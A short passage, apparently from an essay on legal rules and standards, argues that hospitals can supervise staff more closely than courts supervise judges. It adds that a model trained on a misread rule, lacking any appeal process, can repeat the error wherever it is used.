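These institutions have the advantage that they can supervise their staff more closely than judicial independence allows anyone to supervise a judge. A hospital, for example, can inspect its logs, require a second reader and retrain a doctor who skips steps. It should therefore borrow the parts of court rules that work through settings, tests and records, and be wary of the standards, which depend on appeals to settle what they mean.

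Companies that train models are in a similar position to the benefits office. Their training process has nothing like an appeal court, as He and colleagues point out. A judge's misreading of a rule mostly affects the people in that judge's cases until a higher court corrects it, but a model that learns the same misreading can repeat it in every court that uses the model.
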